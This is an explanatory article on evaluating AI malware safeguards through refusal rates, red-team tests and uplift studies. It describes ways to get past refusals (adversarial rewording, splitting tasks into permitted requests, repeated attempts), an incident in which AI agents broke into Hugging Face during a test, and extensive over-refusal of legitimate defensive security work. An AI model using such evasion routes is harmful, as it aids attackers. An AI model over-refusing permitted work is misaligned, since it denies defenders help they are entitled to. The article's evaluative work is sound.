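# How to judge malware safeguards in frontier AI models by refusal rates, red-team tests and uplift studies

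## What malware safeguards do and what it means to judge them

Malware is software written to damage a computer, take control of it without permission or spy on its user. The best-known kind is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. Other kinds steal passwords, record keystrokes or leave a way in for later intruders. For a long time, an attacker who wanted malware needed either the skill to program it or the money to buy it. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, write working code on request. Developers now also sell them as agents, which use tools in a loop and can execute commands themselves. These abilities can help attackers as well as ordinary programmers.

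Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models try to withhold that help from attackers. A safeguard is anything a developer adds to stop misuse: trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, limits on who gets access, and account monitoring. Evaluators rely mainly on three measures to judge whether safeguards work. The refusal rate is the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that a model declines. In red-team elicitation, experts try to get the most harmful help they can from a model, with its safeguards on or off. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than similar people do without it. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

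### The safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reports that developers generally layer several safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a useful example because it has all the main kinds. The details come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model.

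Refusals come from training. OpenAI trained Astra to decline requests that its cyber policy forbids, including when prompts are written to defeat those refusals. It also trained a stricter setting, which it switches on for accounts it considers higher risk. In that setting, Astra also refuses most dual-use requests, which both attackers and defenders could have reason to make. The same model therefore has different refusal rates for different accounts. The Frontier Model Forum lists as a limitation of refusal training that it leaves the underlying ability in place, and adds that further training on harmful material can undo the refusals.

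Classifiers are separate models that monitor the conversation as it happens. For Astra, a fast classifier flags messages about cybersecurity and passes them to a slower model, which categorizes the answer using OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor Astra's internal activity. When that activity suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system withholds the text until a further check clears it.

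Restricted access means that only some customers get certain abilities. For instance, Astra's classifiers block the general public from developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that chain several flaws together, while OpenAI lets security professionals whose identity it has verified do some of this work.

The last safeguard is the account ban. OpenAI reviews accounts whose activity passes a risk threshold and can then tighten an account's settings, restrict its access, suspend it or ban it. OpenAI calls this a coarse tool, since legitimate security work can pass the same threshold.

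A test that sends requests one at a time to a model on its own covers only refusals, each of which concerns a single answer. It doesn't cover the other safeguards in the list, such as bans, which may follow from weeks of behaviour.

### The people whom safeguards are meant to stop

Novices have little experience of programming and none of breaking into systems. They need help at nearly every step of the attack chain, the ordered steps from first access to the final goal. They also cannot easily tell a working answer from a broken one. A refusal at any one step may stop them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that most of the cyber thresholds developers have set for themselves concern attackers with little skill.

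Models may make the most difference to technically able non-specialists, such as software engineers or system administrators, who know how computers work but have never attacked them for a living. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, concluded in its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model from February 2026, that the model offered a notable boost particularly to moderately skilled operators. Irregular based this judgement on benchmark results, which are weaker evidence than a trial with people would be. Refusals also restrict this group less than they restrict novices. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists as an "under-studied" risk that an attacker might get some help from many small requests, each low-risk and therefore permitted. Someone who can already program is better able to combine the answers.

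Criminal groups can buy malware, and often buy stolen passwords and access as well, so a model's refusal to write ransomware does not stop them from getting it. A model might, however, help them attack more victims with the same number of people. The most effective safeguard against this is probably the account ban, because it interrupts sustained use. Banned users can still return under new identities, which OpenAI counts among the remaining risks, or move to another company's model. For this group, the relevant measure is marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what attackers could already do with other tools, including other models.

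State teams have their own specialists, time and tools. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that such actors may get less immediate value from AI, though they could also do the greatest harm. OpenAI's pre-release tests of Astra make the first claim look less certain. OpenAI's experts supervised the tests for safety but gave the model no ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Such work would save even a skilled team time, so a safeguard that blocks it would hinder a state far more than a refusal to write a simple keylogger.

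OpenAI's assessment focuses mainly on the upper end of this range. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI distinguished sustained campaigns that could cause severe harm from "conventional cyber abuse", such as phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. Its policy forbids help with both. But its formal finding that the safeguards are sufficient concerns the severe campaigns, and doesn't establish that the safeguards are sufficient against everyday ransomware.

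### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Judging malware safeguards involves three separate questions: what a model can do, whether the safeguards stop it from doing that for a user, and whether the model's help would change what an attacker achieves. Public discussion constantly confuses them, partly because people use the word "safe" to answer all three.

Capability tests measure what the model can do. A common form is the capture-the-flag challenge, a security exercise in which the player breaks into a test system to find a hidden string. A more demanding form places an agent in a simulated company network. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of OpenAI's 15 network scenarios, while the previous model completed 8. To measure the full extent of an ability, testers often use a helpful-only model, a version of the same model without the training or filters that make it refuse. Red-teamers can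 also try to draw out the full ability with the safeguards turned off.

The refusal rate and red-team elicitation with the safeguards on both test whether the safeguards hold. The refusal rate is measured on requests written in advance. Red-teamers adapt, so their results are better evidence than the refusal rate of how the safeguards hold up against a determined attacker, but weaker evidence of how they handle ordinary requests.

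Refusals can invalidate a capability test. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 63.33% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge in biology, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90.00%, above the baseline. The gap can be wider in cybersecurity. With its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that asked for proof-of-concept exploits, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 5%. With the access that OpenAI gives to verified defenders, Astra completed 92% and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 90%. Taken as measures of ability, the low figures would wrongly suggest that neither model can write an exploit and that Astra is the worse of the two.

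Uplift measures whether a model's help makes a difference to what people can do. An uplift trial compares participants who have the model with a control group who work without it, usually with ordinary internet access. A model may answer every request and produce no uplift, because the answers do not work or a search engine would have done as well. It may also produce some uplift while refusing nearly everything, if participants were stuck at a single point and the model got them past it. A trial that includes both the helpful-only model and the safeguarded model (the one the public gets) can also estimate how much uplift the safeguards prevent.

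A high capability score also doesn't establish what would happen in a real attack. OpenAI concedes that its simulated networks have no defenders who might notice and interrupt the intruder, and less clutter than real networks. But it also treats its results as a lower bound on capability, since the model could do better with better tools or more time.

### Why safeguards now carry the argument for release

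Until early 2026, OpenAI could make a simpler argument because its models had not reached the "High" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rulebook for severe risks. OpenAI described GPT-5.2-Codex as very capable in cybersecurity but below High. If someone got past that model's safeguards, the company could still say that the capabilities they reached were limited.

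That changed on February 5, 2026, when OpenAI, as a precaution, treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability. High means, roughly, that a model removes the bottlenecks to attacking at scale, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable, but chose the level "because we cannot rule out the possibility". The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests, which the company regarded as necessary for the level but not sufficient. Irregular's results gave some reason for doubt, since the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks.

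On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the next level, "Critical". By September 1, the company said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed the model met the threshold. A model meets it if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit zero-day flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about, at every level of severity in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when a user gives it only a general goal.

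Outside evidence supports a large jump in ability, but perhaps not every part of the threshold. According to OpenAI's system card, Irregular saw Astra solve nine of ten CyScenarioBench challenges at least once, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its separate test of real software and hardware. The designation therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's expert-led tests on a browser and an operating system. Outsiders cannot repeat these tests because the company is withholding the product names while the flaws may remain unpatched.

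OpenAI still released Astra, stating in *Path to Astra* that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It could no longer argue that the model was incapable of doing much damage, so an error about the safeguards would do more harm than it would have a year earlier. OpenAI has since also given a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model for security research, and in November 2026 opened it only to selected customers it had vetted, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Restricted access is the main safeguard for GPT-6 Cyber, but Astra has far more users and so has to rely more on refusals and classifiers.

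### What a refusal rate of 95% would mean

OpenAI reported a refusal rate of 91.5% for Astra, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, OpenAI tested Astra without the classifiers and other production safeguards, using a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had generated to get past the refusals of earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI points out that Sol's low score was to be expected, because the prompts were aimed at models of its generation. The full product should do better than 91.5% on these prompts because it has more layers of safeguards, but it might do worse against a person who studies Astra in particular.

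*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen public sets of malicious-code requests and concludes that their refusal rates measure different things and cannot be compared directly. Some requests ask for an explanation of how a kind of malware works, while others ask for a working program, and a model may treat the two quite differently.

A refusal rate alone doesn't measure how much harm a model's malware safeguards prevent. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 95% of 400 malware requests. The rate would be the same whether the twenty answers it gave were all textbook explanations or broken code, or included a working tool that the user could not have found elsewhere. Attackers can also ask again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, twenty attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one answer. Real attempts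 are not independent, and users might lose their account after twenty suspicious requests, but the refusal rate doesn't reflect that either.

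## How refusal rates are measured and what the numbers say

To measure a refusal rate, evaluators write a set of harmful requests, send each one to the model, label each answer as a refusal or as compliance, and divide the number of refusals by the number of requests. Each step involves choices, some of which can change the rate by tens of percentage points, so two careful teams can report very different rates for the same model.

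### Writing the requests

Whether code is harmful often depends on who runs it and on whose computer. A program that encrypts every file in a folder could be a backup tool or part of a ransomware attack. Test writers can avoid this ambiguity by stating the harmful purpose in the request, so that refusing is plainly the right answer. CyberSecEval, which Meta released in December 2023, was an early large test of this kind. Young and Moody describe it as 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, 100 for each of ten categories from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

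Later test sets mixed different kinds of request, and the mix strongly affects the refusal rate. *RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven models with 473 requests and found an average refusal rate of 28.71%. The models refused 40.36% of the time when the request described the malicious program in words, but only 11.52% of the time when it supplied malicious code to complete or translate. The rate was 60.80% on the 80 requests with openly malicious wording, compared with 28.43% on neutrally worded ones.

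The headline figure, 28.71%, is an average of these results, weighted by how many requests of each kind the researchers wrote. With the same answers, the models would have scored about 26% if the numbers of word and code requests had been equal, and about 61% if all the requests had been openly malicious.

Test designers also choose whether to ask for an explanation of malware or for the malware itself. Young and Moody report that thirteen models specialized in coding refused nearly all requests to explain harmful topics but refused matching requests for working code less often, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. The reverse would be preferable, since working code is usually more dangerous than an explanation. The figures come from Young and Moody's own unpublished work, so outsiders cannot yet check the requests or the labels behind them.

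If the gap is real, the refusal rate on a test set that mixes requests for explanations and code is hard to interpret, because it depends on the proportion of each. Suppose a model refuses 99% of requests for explanations and 60% of requests for code. It would refuse about 91% of a set with four explanation requests for every code request, but about 68% if the proportions were reversed.

The thirteen sets that Young and Moody reviewed also vary in size, from 100 to 12,662 prompts. The smallest, JailbreakBench, covers misuse of all kinds. Only about ten of its requests concern malware or hacking, so one changed answer moves its malware result by about ten percentage points. Language models wrote the largest set, CySecBench, so its size reflects how easily a model can produce variations more than how many kinds of attack the set covers.

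The sets don't share a list of malware categories either. RMCBench has 11, and a set called MOCHA has 13. Another, CIRCLE, covers only requests to run code that exhausts a computer's processor, memory or disk. On CIRCLE, OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of the risky requests and GPT-4.1 refused 0.5%. These low rates don't establish that the two models had almost no safeguards against malware in general, because code that fills a disk is much less alarming than ransomware and the models may well have treated it differently.

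It is also unclear how closely these requests resemble what attackers type. To write theirs, Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize the code in 392 popular public repositories, then checked and edited the summaries by hand. The requests are therefore based on real malicious code, but only code that people publish openly. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which documents a general safety test, lists as a limitation that its prompts are artificial and do not come from recorded conversations with malicious users.

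Developers change their minds about what a model should refuse. Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that the model will let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Claude Opus 5 does. If an older test set labels these requests as harmful, a model with this policy will have a lower refusal rate on it even when its safeguards work as Anthropic intended.

### Running the model

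Developers usually offer a model through both an app and an API, the interface that other programs use, and the model can respond differently in each. The app adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in the app's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, compared with the API without a system prompt. An API test may therefore understate the safeguards that app users face, but it is still the right test of how the model would respond to an attacker who uses the API.

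Running the model as an agent can matter more. Young and Moody cite JAWS-Bench, a 2025 test of coding agents in which attacks succeeded about 1.6 times as often when the model ran as an agent as when it only answered a prompt. Coding agents are now a common way to use these models, so a refusal rate measured in plain chat may not apply to the product many programmers now use.

Evaluators also decide whether to send a request plainly or in a form meant to get past refusals. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference with MalwareBench, a set of 320 handwritten malicious requests and 3,520 adversarial versions of them. The average refusal rate was 60.93% for the plain requests and 39.92% for the adversarial versions.

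Adversarial wording does not always lower the refusal rate. In RMCBench, models refused 36.18% of the adversarial versions of neutrally worded requests, a higher rate than for the neutral wording alone. Chen and colleagues took the adversarial wording from a public website, and perhaps some developers had already trained their models to recognize it. A fixed set of adversarial prompts can become easier for models to refuse as developers learn what is in it.

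Because of choices like these, evaluators can measure different things under the same test name. The entry for Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, a general test of 400 harmful requests, describes two versions. The version on Stanford's HELM leaderboard sends each request directly to the model and grades the answers with its own classifier. The original combined the requests with 16 attack methods and used a different classifier. Two HarmBench scores may therefore have little in common apart from the list of harmful behaviours.

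A model can also answer the same request differently on different runs. Suppose it complies with each request one time in ten. If evaluators run every request once, they will measure a refusal rate of about 90%. If they run each request ten times and count it as refused only when the model refuses every time, they will measure about 35%. Both figures are correct, though the second is closer to what a persistent attacker would experience.

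### Labelling the answers

A model that says it won't help has refused, and one that returns a complete keylogger has complied. Answers are harder to label when the model explains how keyloggers work but leaves out the code, writes a harmless imitation, or returns a program that doesn't run. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns early in a conversation, for example by asking what a program is for before starting work. That question is neither a refusal nor compliance, but a test with only two labels has to count it as one or the other.

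Li and colleagues partly solve this problem by scoring each answer twice, once for whether the model refused and once for quality, on four levels from irrelevant text to fully working malicious code. The quality score matters because their 29 models ranged from 350 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, to 671 billion. A very small model may produce nonsense instead of refusing because it can't interpret the request. Its refusal rate would be low, but its quality scores would show that it had given little help.

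People can label a few hundred answers by hand, but larger tests usually rely on a judge model. Li and colleagues checked theirs against 300 answers that three experts had labelled. GPT-4o agreed with the experts about 80% of the time, and about 90% when the four quality levels were merged into two. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them only about 67% of the time. The judge model can therefore affect the results as much as the requests do.

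Researchers often measure how consistently several people or models label the same answers with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa. It corrects for the fact that labellers will sometimes agree by luck. The formula is

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed agreement, which is the share of pairs of labellers who chose the same label for an answer, averaged over all the answers. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the labellers assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they really did. It equals the sum of the squares of the labels' overall shares. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

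Correcting for chance agreement is especially important when a model refuses most requests. Suppose 90% of all labels are "refusal" and 10% are "compliance", so that chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. If pairs of labellers agree on 91% of answers, kappa is only (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The labellers agree mostly because nearly every answer is a refusal, and they may disagree about many of the rare cases of apparent compliance, which matter most.

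None of the thirteen sets that Young and Moody reviewed reports a Fleiss' kappa for its refusal labels, so readers have no common measure of how far to trust them. The labels may still be right, and some sets take a different approach, such as running the generated code and recording what happens. Even a high kappa would not prove the labels right, because judge models can share the same mistake. Young and Moody recommend a panel of judge models from different companies, which should make shared mistakes less likely.

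Labelling errors also distort the refusal rate in a predictable way. Suppose a judge model is wrong 10% of the time in each direction: it labels 10% of refusals as compliance and 10% of compliant answers as refusals. A model that really refuses 95% of requests will get a measured rate of

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

or 86%. A model that really refuses 85% will measure 78%. The judge has lowered both scores and reduced the gap between the models from ten points to eight.

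The errors have a worse effect on the list of apparent failures. For the better model, the judge labels 14 in every 100 answers as compliance, but on average only 4.5 of these are real compliance and the other 9.5 are mislabelled refusals. A developer who studied these failures to fix the model would spend about two-thirds of the time on answers that didn't need fixing.

Comparisons between tests with different judges are even less reliable. A perfect judge would give the weaker model its true refusal rate of 85%, while the flawed judge gives the stronger model 86%. The published figures would make the models look almost equal, although the weaker one complies with three times as many harmful requests.

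### Dividing the refusals by the requests

To calculate a refusal rate, evaluators have to decide how to count requests that a provider's filter blocks before the model sees them. Ubicloud, a cloud company that compared open models with a leading closed one, left blocked prompts out of the denominator and reported them separately, because it wanted to measure the model and not the provider's filter. Suppose a filter blocks 40 of 100 requests and the model refuses 45 of the remaining 60. Ubicloud's method gives a refusal rate of 75%, which reflects the model's training. Counting blocked requests as refusals gives 85%, which reflects what a user of the service would experience.

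A refusal rate is more precise when it is measured on more requests. If a model refuses 95% of 100 requests, the usual 95% margin of error is about four percentage points either way. With 400 requests, it is about two. These margins assume that the requests are independent samples, which they often are not. For example, the 3,520 adversarial prompts in MalwareBench all come from 320 original requests, so they provide less information than 3,520 independent requests would. MLCommons lists prompt sampling as one source of uncertainty in its own test, along with errors by the judge model and variation in a model's answers.

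A low average refusal rate can reflect which models the researchers chose as much as the state of safeguards at the time. The 28.71% in RMCBench is an average over eleven models. Llama-2-13B had the highest rate, at 48.84%. ChatGPT-4 came sixth, at 35.73%, behind models with far less ability to write code.

### What the published figures say

The following figures come from public test sets and from developers' system cards.

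| Test | Requests | Models | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMCBench (2024) | 473 requests of mixed kinds | Average of 11 models | 28.71% |
| MalwareBench (2025) | 320 plain requests | Average of 29 models | 60.93% |
| MalwareBench (2025) | 3,520 adversarial versions | Average of 29 models | 39.92% |
| Anthropic's agentic coding test (2025) | 150 requests that its usage policy prohibits | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% |
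| OpenAI's adversarial cyber test (2026) | Prompts generated to get past earlier models' refusals | GPT-6 Astra, without classifiers | 91.5% |

Safeguards on leading models have probably improved, but the rise in refusal rates in the table, from under 30% in 2024 to over 90% in 2026, is poor evidence of it. MalwareBench's 60.93% for plain requests is almost identical to RMCBench's 60.80% for openly malicious requests a year earlier, so the apparent doubling between the two headline figures could come largely from the different mix of requests. According to Young and Moody, models with safety training refused nearly 100% of the plainly worded harmful requests in the original tests of another request set, AdvBench, in 2023, before either benchmark existed. About a quarter of those requests asked for executable code.

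The last two rows don't show that Opus 4.5 has better safeguards than Astra, either, because Anthropic used requests that its policy prohibits, while OpenAI used prompts designed to defeat refusals. The Opus 4.5 result also has a margin of error. If the 150 requests were a random sample of malicious coding requests, a model that complied with 2% of them would have about a 5% chance of refusing all 150.

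Anthropic's own results for Opus 4.5 varied with the setting. The press report *Anthropic's new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle* gives the perfect score on the 150 requests, but adds that the model did worse in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The Claude Code test included requests for malware and for code to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The perfect score alone therefore doesn't show how the model performed in the product that programmers were most likely to use.

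Opus 4.5 scored 99.78% on harmful requests of all kinds. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* calls this test saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. Anthropic's system card for the next version, Opus 4.6, included experimental tests with more difficult requests. Harder requests leave some room for models' scores to differ, but the results can't be compared directly with earlier scores, so a lower rate on the new tests wouldn't mean that the model had become less safe.

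Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Comparisons between two versions of a model in the same product are easier to interpret than comparisons between companies. Developers should publish refusal rates for both harmful and legitimate requests, since a model can improve its score on harmful ones by becoming more cautious about everything.

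### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Outsiders cannot compare developers' figures if each developer chooses its own requests and judges. An independent evaluator can reduce this problem by running the same tests on every model. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched such a comparison on December 1, 2026 (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). Its Safety Index combines four public evaluations (FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA) with AA-Safety-Adversarial, which the company developed to test whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

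Newer tests such as FORTRESS address some of the weaknesses of older ones. Scale Labs, which runs the original version, pairs every adversarial request with a harmless counterpart, so a model can't score well by refusing everything on the topic. It also gives its panel of judge models a separate marking guide for each request. This should make borderline answers easier to label consistently, though the judges can still be wrong.

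The index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, and gives more weight to refusals. If refusals counted twice as much, for example, a model that refused 98% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 92, the same as a model that refused 90% and answered 96%. The first would suit a company worried mainly about misuse, and the second a company whose staff often ask legitimate questions about security. Anyone choosing between them would need to look at the two rates separately.

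Artificial Analysis restricts the index to harms that are almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use. This makes the right answer clear and avoids penalizing a developer for a defensible policy, but it excludes the dual-use requests on which cybersecurity policies differ most. A model could score very well on the index and still give an attacker a lot of help with tasks that a professional security tester also performs. The index also covers other harms, such as self-harm and child safety, so a good overall score may hide a weak result on malicious code.

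The company tests open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on its own computers without safety filters. It tests proprietary models through their developers' services. It aims to reproduce the conditions a motivated attacker would face. An attacker who downloads a model can leave out any filter its developer recommends, but a customer using a proprietary model cannot switch its filters off. This seems the right choice for judging exposure to misuse, but a gap between an open-weight model and a proprietary one may come from the proprietary model's filters rather than better training. Even the open-weight model's score may overstate its resistance to misuse, since an attacker can also train away its refusals.

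### What refusal rates are good for

Refusal rates have advantages over the other measures. Once a test set and a judge model exist, rerunning the test costs little and needs no human participants. Other teams can repeat it if the evaluators publish the requests, the settings and the judge. Developers can also run it on every new version before release, which would be nearly impossible with a trial that takes weeks.

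Refusal rates are most useful for detecting when a new version of a model refuses less than the last. Suppose a developer tests each version on the same 400 requests, and the refusal rate drops from 95% to 88%. The new version has complied with 28 more requests. Because the requests haven't changed, the developer can compare the two versions' answers one by one and look for a pattern, such as new failures in a single programming language. A flawed judge matters less here than in a comparison between companies. If the judge mislabeled 10% of refusals and 10% of compliant answers, the measured rate would still fall by 5.6 points on average, as long as the judge made the same kinds of error on both versions.

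But a refusal rate that holds steady or rises is much weaker evidence that the safeguards still work. A constant rate can hide a change, because a new version might refuse the twenty requests that its predecessor answered and answer twenty others. A rising rate may mean only that the developer has trained the model on the test. Most of the thirteen public sets are free to download, so their requests can end up in training data by accident. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on new models, keeps its test items private for this reason, but outsiders then have to trust the evaluator's choice of requests and labels.

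The refusal rate can rise even when a model becomes more useful to attackers. For example, it goes up if a new version refuses ten more requests for textbook explanations but answers two requests for working ransomware that the old version refused.

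## Refusals of legitimate security work

A refusal prevents harm only if the person asking meant to cause some. Much security work looks like an attack when the model sees only a short request. Defenders analyze malware to learn what it does, run exploits against their own systems to check that a patch works, and scan their own networks for openings an intruder would look for. They use the same terms as attackers because they are discussing the same things.

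Models can also refuse to help defenders during a security incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models then refused to help with critical defensive work, and that Hugging Face switched to open-weight models that it hosted itself.

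### The false refusal rate

The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that a model declines. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *CyberSecEval 2* to accompany Meta's earlier test of harmful cyber requests, after noticing that training a model to reject unsafe requests could make it reject harmless ones too. To measure this, they wrote "borderline" requests, which concern security and may look malicious but are harmless.

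Several of the tested models refused fewer than 15% of the borderline requests, but CodeLlama-70B, a Meta model specialized in coding, refused 70%. It did nearly as well as the best models of the time at refusing harmful requests, although earlier CodeLlama models had been unusually compliant. The new model refused most security requests, whether harmful or borderline, so anyone who looked only at the harmful ones would have wrongly concluded that Meta had fixed the problem. Many other models refused most of the harmful requests and still answered most of the borderline ones, so safety did not require this many refusals.

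A false refusal rate depends heavily on which legitimate requests the evaluators choose. MOCHA, one of the test sets Young and Moody discuss, pairs malicious requests with general programming exercises. Few models would mistake a sorting exercise for an attack, so a low false refusal rate on such exercises is weak evidence of how a model would respond to a malware analyst's requests.

### Requests from a cyber defence competition

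*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) measured refusals of real requests from defenders. The researchers analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. They treated every request as legitimate because the students were defending. They tested three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

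| Requests | Share counted as refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 6.6% |
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack terms | 30.5% |
| Without attack terms | 11.2% |
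| With a statement of authorization | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorization | 11.6% |

*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Scale's summary of the study (Campbell, 2026), describes the 12.2% as outright refusals. The study's figure also includes deflections, such as advice to consult a professional, and generic answers that leave out the useful details. The share of outright refusals was probably lower.

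The researchers detected refusals with software that searched the answers for typical phrases, including warnings about misuse, so it could count a full answer with a warning as a refusal. To check the software, three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand. The software marked 50% of these as refusals and the researchers marked 35%, and their labels matched on 80%. Therefore, 35 of the 100 answers the software marked were not refusals, and it missed 5 refusals among the other 100.

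Campbell and colleagues conclude that their refusal rates are upper bounds, but this is uncertain. If the error rates in the checked sample held for the whole dataset, the software would have wrongly counted about 102 answers as refusals and missed about 105 real ones. The overall rate would then be roughly right, even though a third of the answers counted as refusals were not refusals. The sample contained only five missed refusals, which is too few to show whether the reported rates are too high.

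Requests that contained attack terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", were 2.72 times as likely to be refused as requests without them. But the two groups also differed in other ways, because someone who writes "payload" is more likely to be analysing malware than reading logs. Going by the published percentages, only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained any of the terms, and the models refused about 36 of these. Around seven in eight of the refused requests therefore contained none of the terms.

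In a further analysis that supports this finding, the researchers trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranked a refused request above an answered one, so random guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that used only attack terms and statements of authorization scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have reacted more to a request's overall resemblance to harmful material than to particular words.

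Stating authorization, for example by mentioning the competition, did not help the students and may have hurt them. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too. When the researchers removed the claims from requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But they describe rewriting only the requests that the models had refused. If so, the rate could hardly have risen, and some of the fall may have come from asking a second time. The study's highest refusal rate, 50% for requests with both attack terms and a claim of authorization, seems to be based on about ten requests.

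Some refusals in the study may also have been appropriate. One student wanted to train competitors with a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The purpose was honest, but a developer could reasonably want its model to refuse.

### Filters on newer models

Saebo and colleagues tested ten much newer models in November 2026. For each of 430 known software flaws, they made three separate requests, asking the models to find and explain the flaw, to write a proof of concept that demonstrates it, and to write an exploit that uses it for an attack. Three security experts rated each proof of concept on a four-level scale by how much work an attacker would still have to do. In their main analysis, the researchers treated the 430 explanations and the 157 proofs of concept on the lower two levels as safe, and the other 703 requests as risky.

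Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. None of the five wrote any proofs of concept, even harmless ones. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest false refusal rate of the five because it refused only five of the 430 requests for explanations. The other two closed models answered some proof-of-concept requests but were poor at telling dangerous ones from harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the lower-risk proof-of-concept requests but only 75.8% of the higher-risk ones.

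Providers' filters, including automatic switches to another model, accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. The models' training contributed little to these results, so developers may be able to reduce false refusals by adjusting a filter, without retraining the model.

The 62% refusal rate is for Claude Opus 5.5, and it probably overstates how much help users are denied. When Anthropic's filter flags a request, the service can pass it to the older Opus 5. Saebo and colleagues stopped the test at that point and recorded a refusal, although Opus 5 might have given a useful answer.

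Stating a purpose had mixed effects. On a smaller set of 50 tasks, Saebo and colleagues added explanations, such as that the user was doing a penetration test for a client or worked on a security team. Opus 5.5 refused every risky request with or without an explanation, but the share of safe requests it answered fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%, depending on the explanation. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate on risky requests fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%. Three other models hardly changed. Stating a purpose can therefore make one model less helpful to defenders and another more helpful to attackers who lie about their purpose.

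### The complaints about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as a restricted public version of Mythos, its powerful cybersecurity model. CyberScoop reported that Fable's safeguards passed requests on sensitive topics such as cybersecurity to older, less powerful models. Security researchers complained within days. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026) relays TechCrunch's reporting of their objections. Valentina Palmiotti, a well-known researcher at IBM X-Force, wrote that Fable rejected anything even indirectly connected with security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, an experienced security researcher, told TechCrunch that simply asking for secure code could get a user moved to Claude Opus 4.8.

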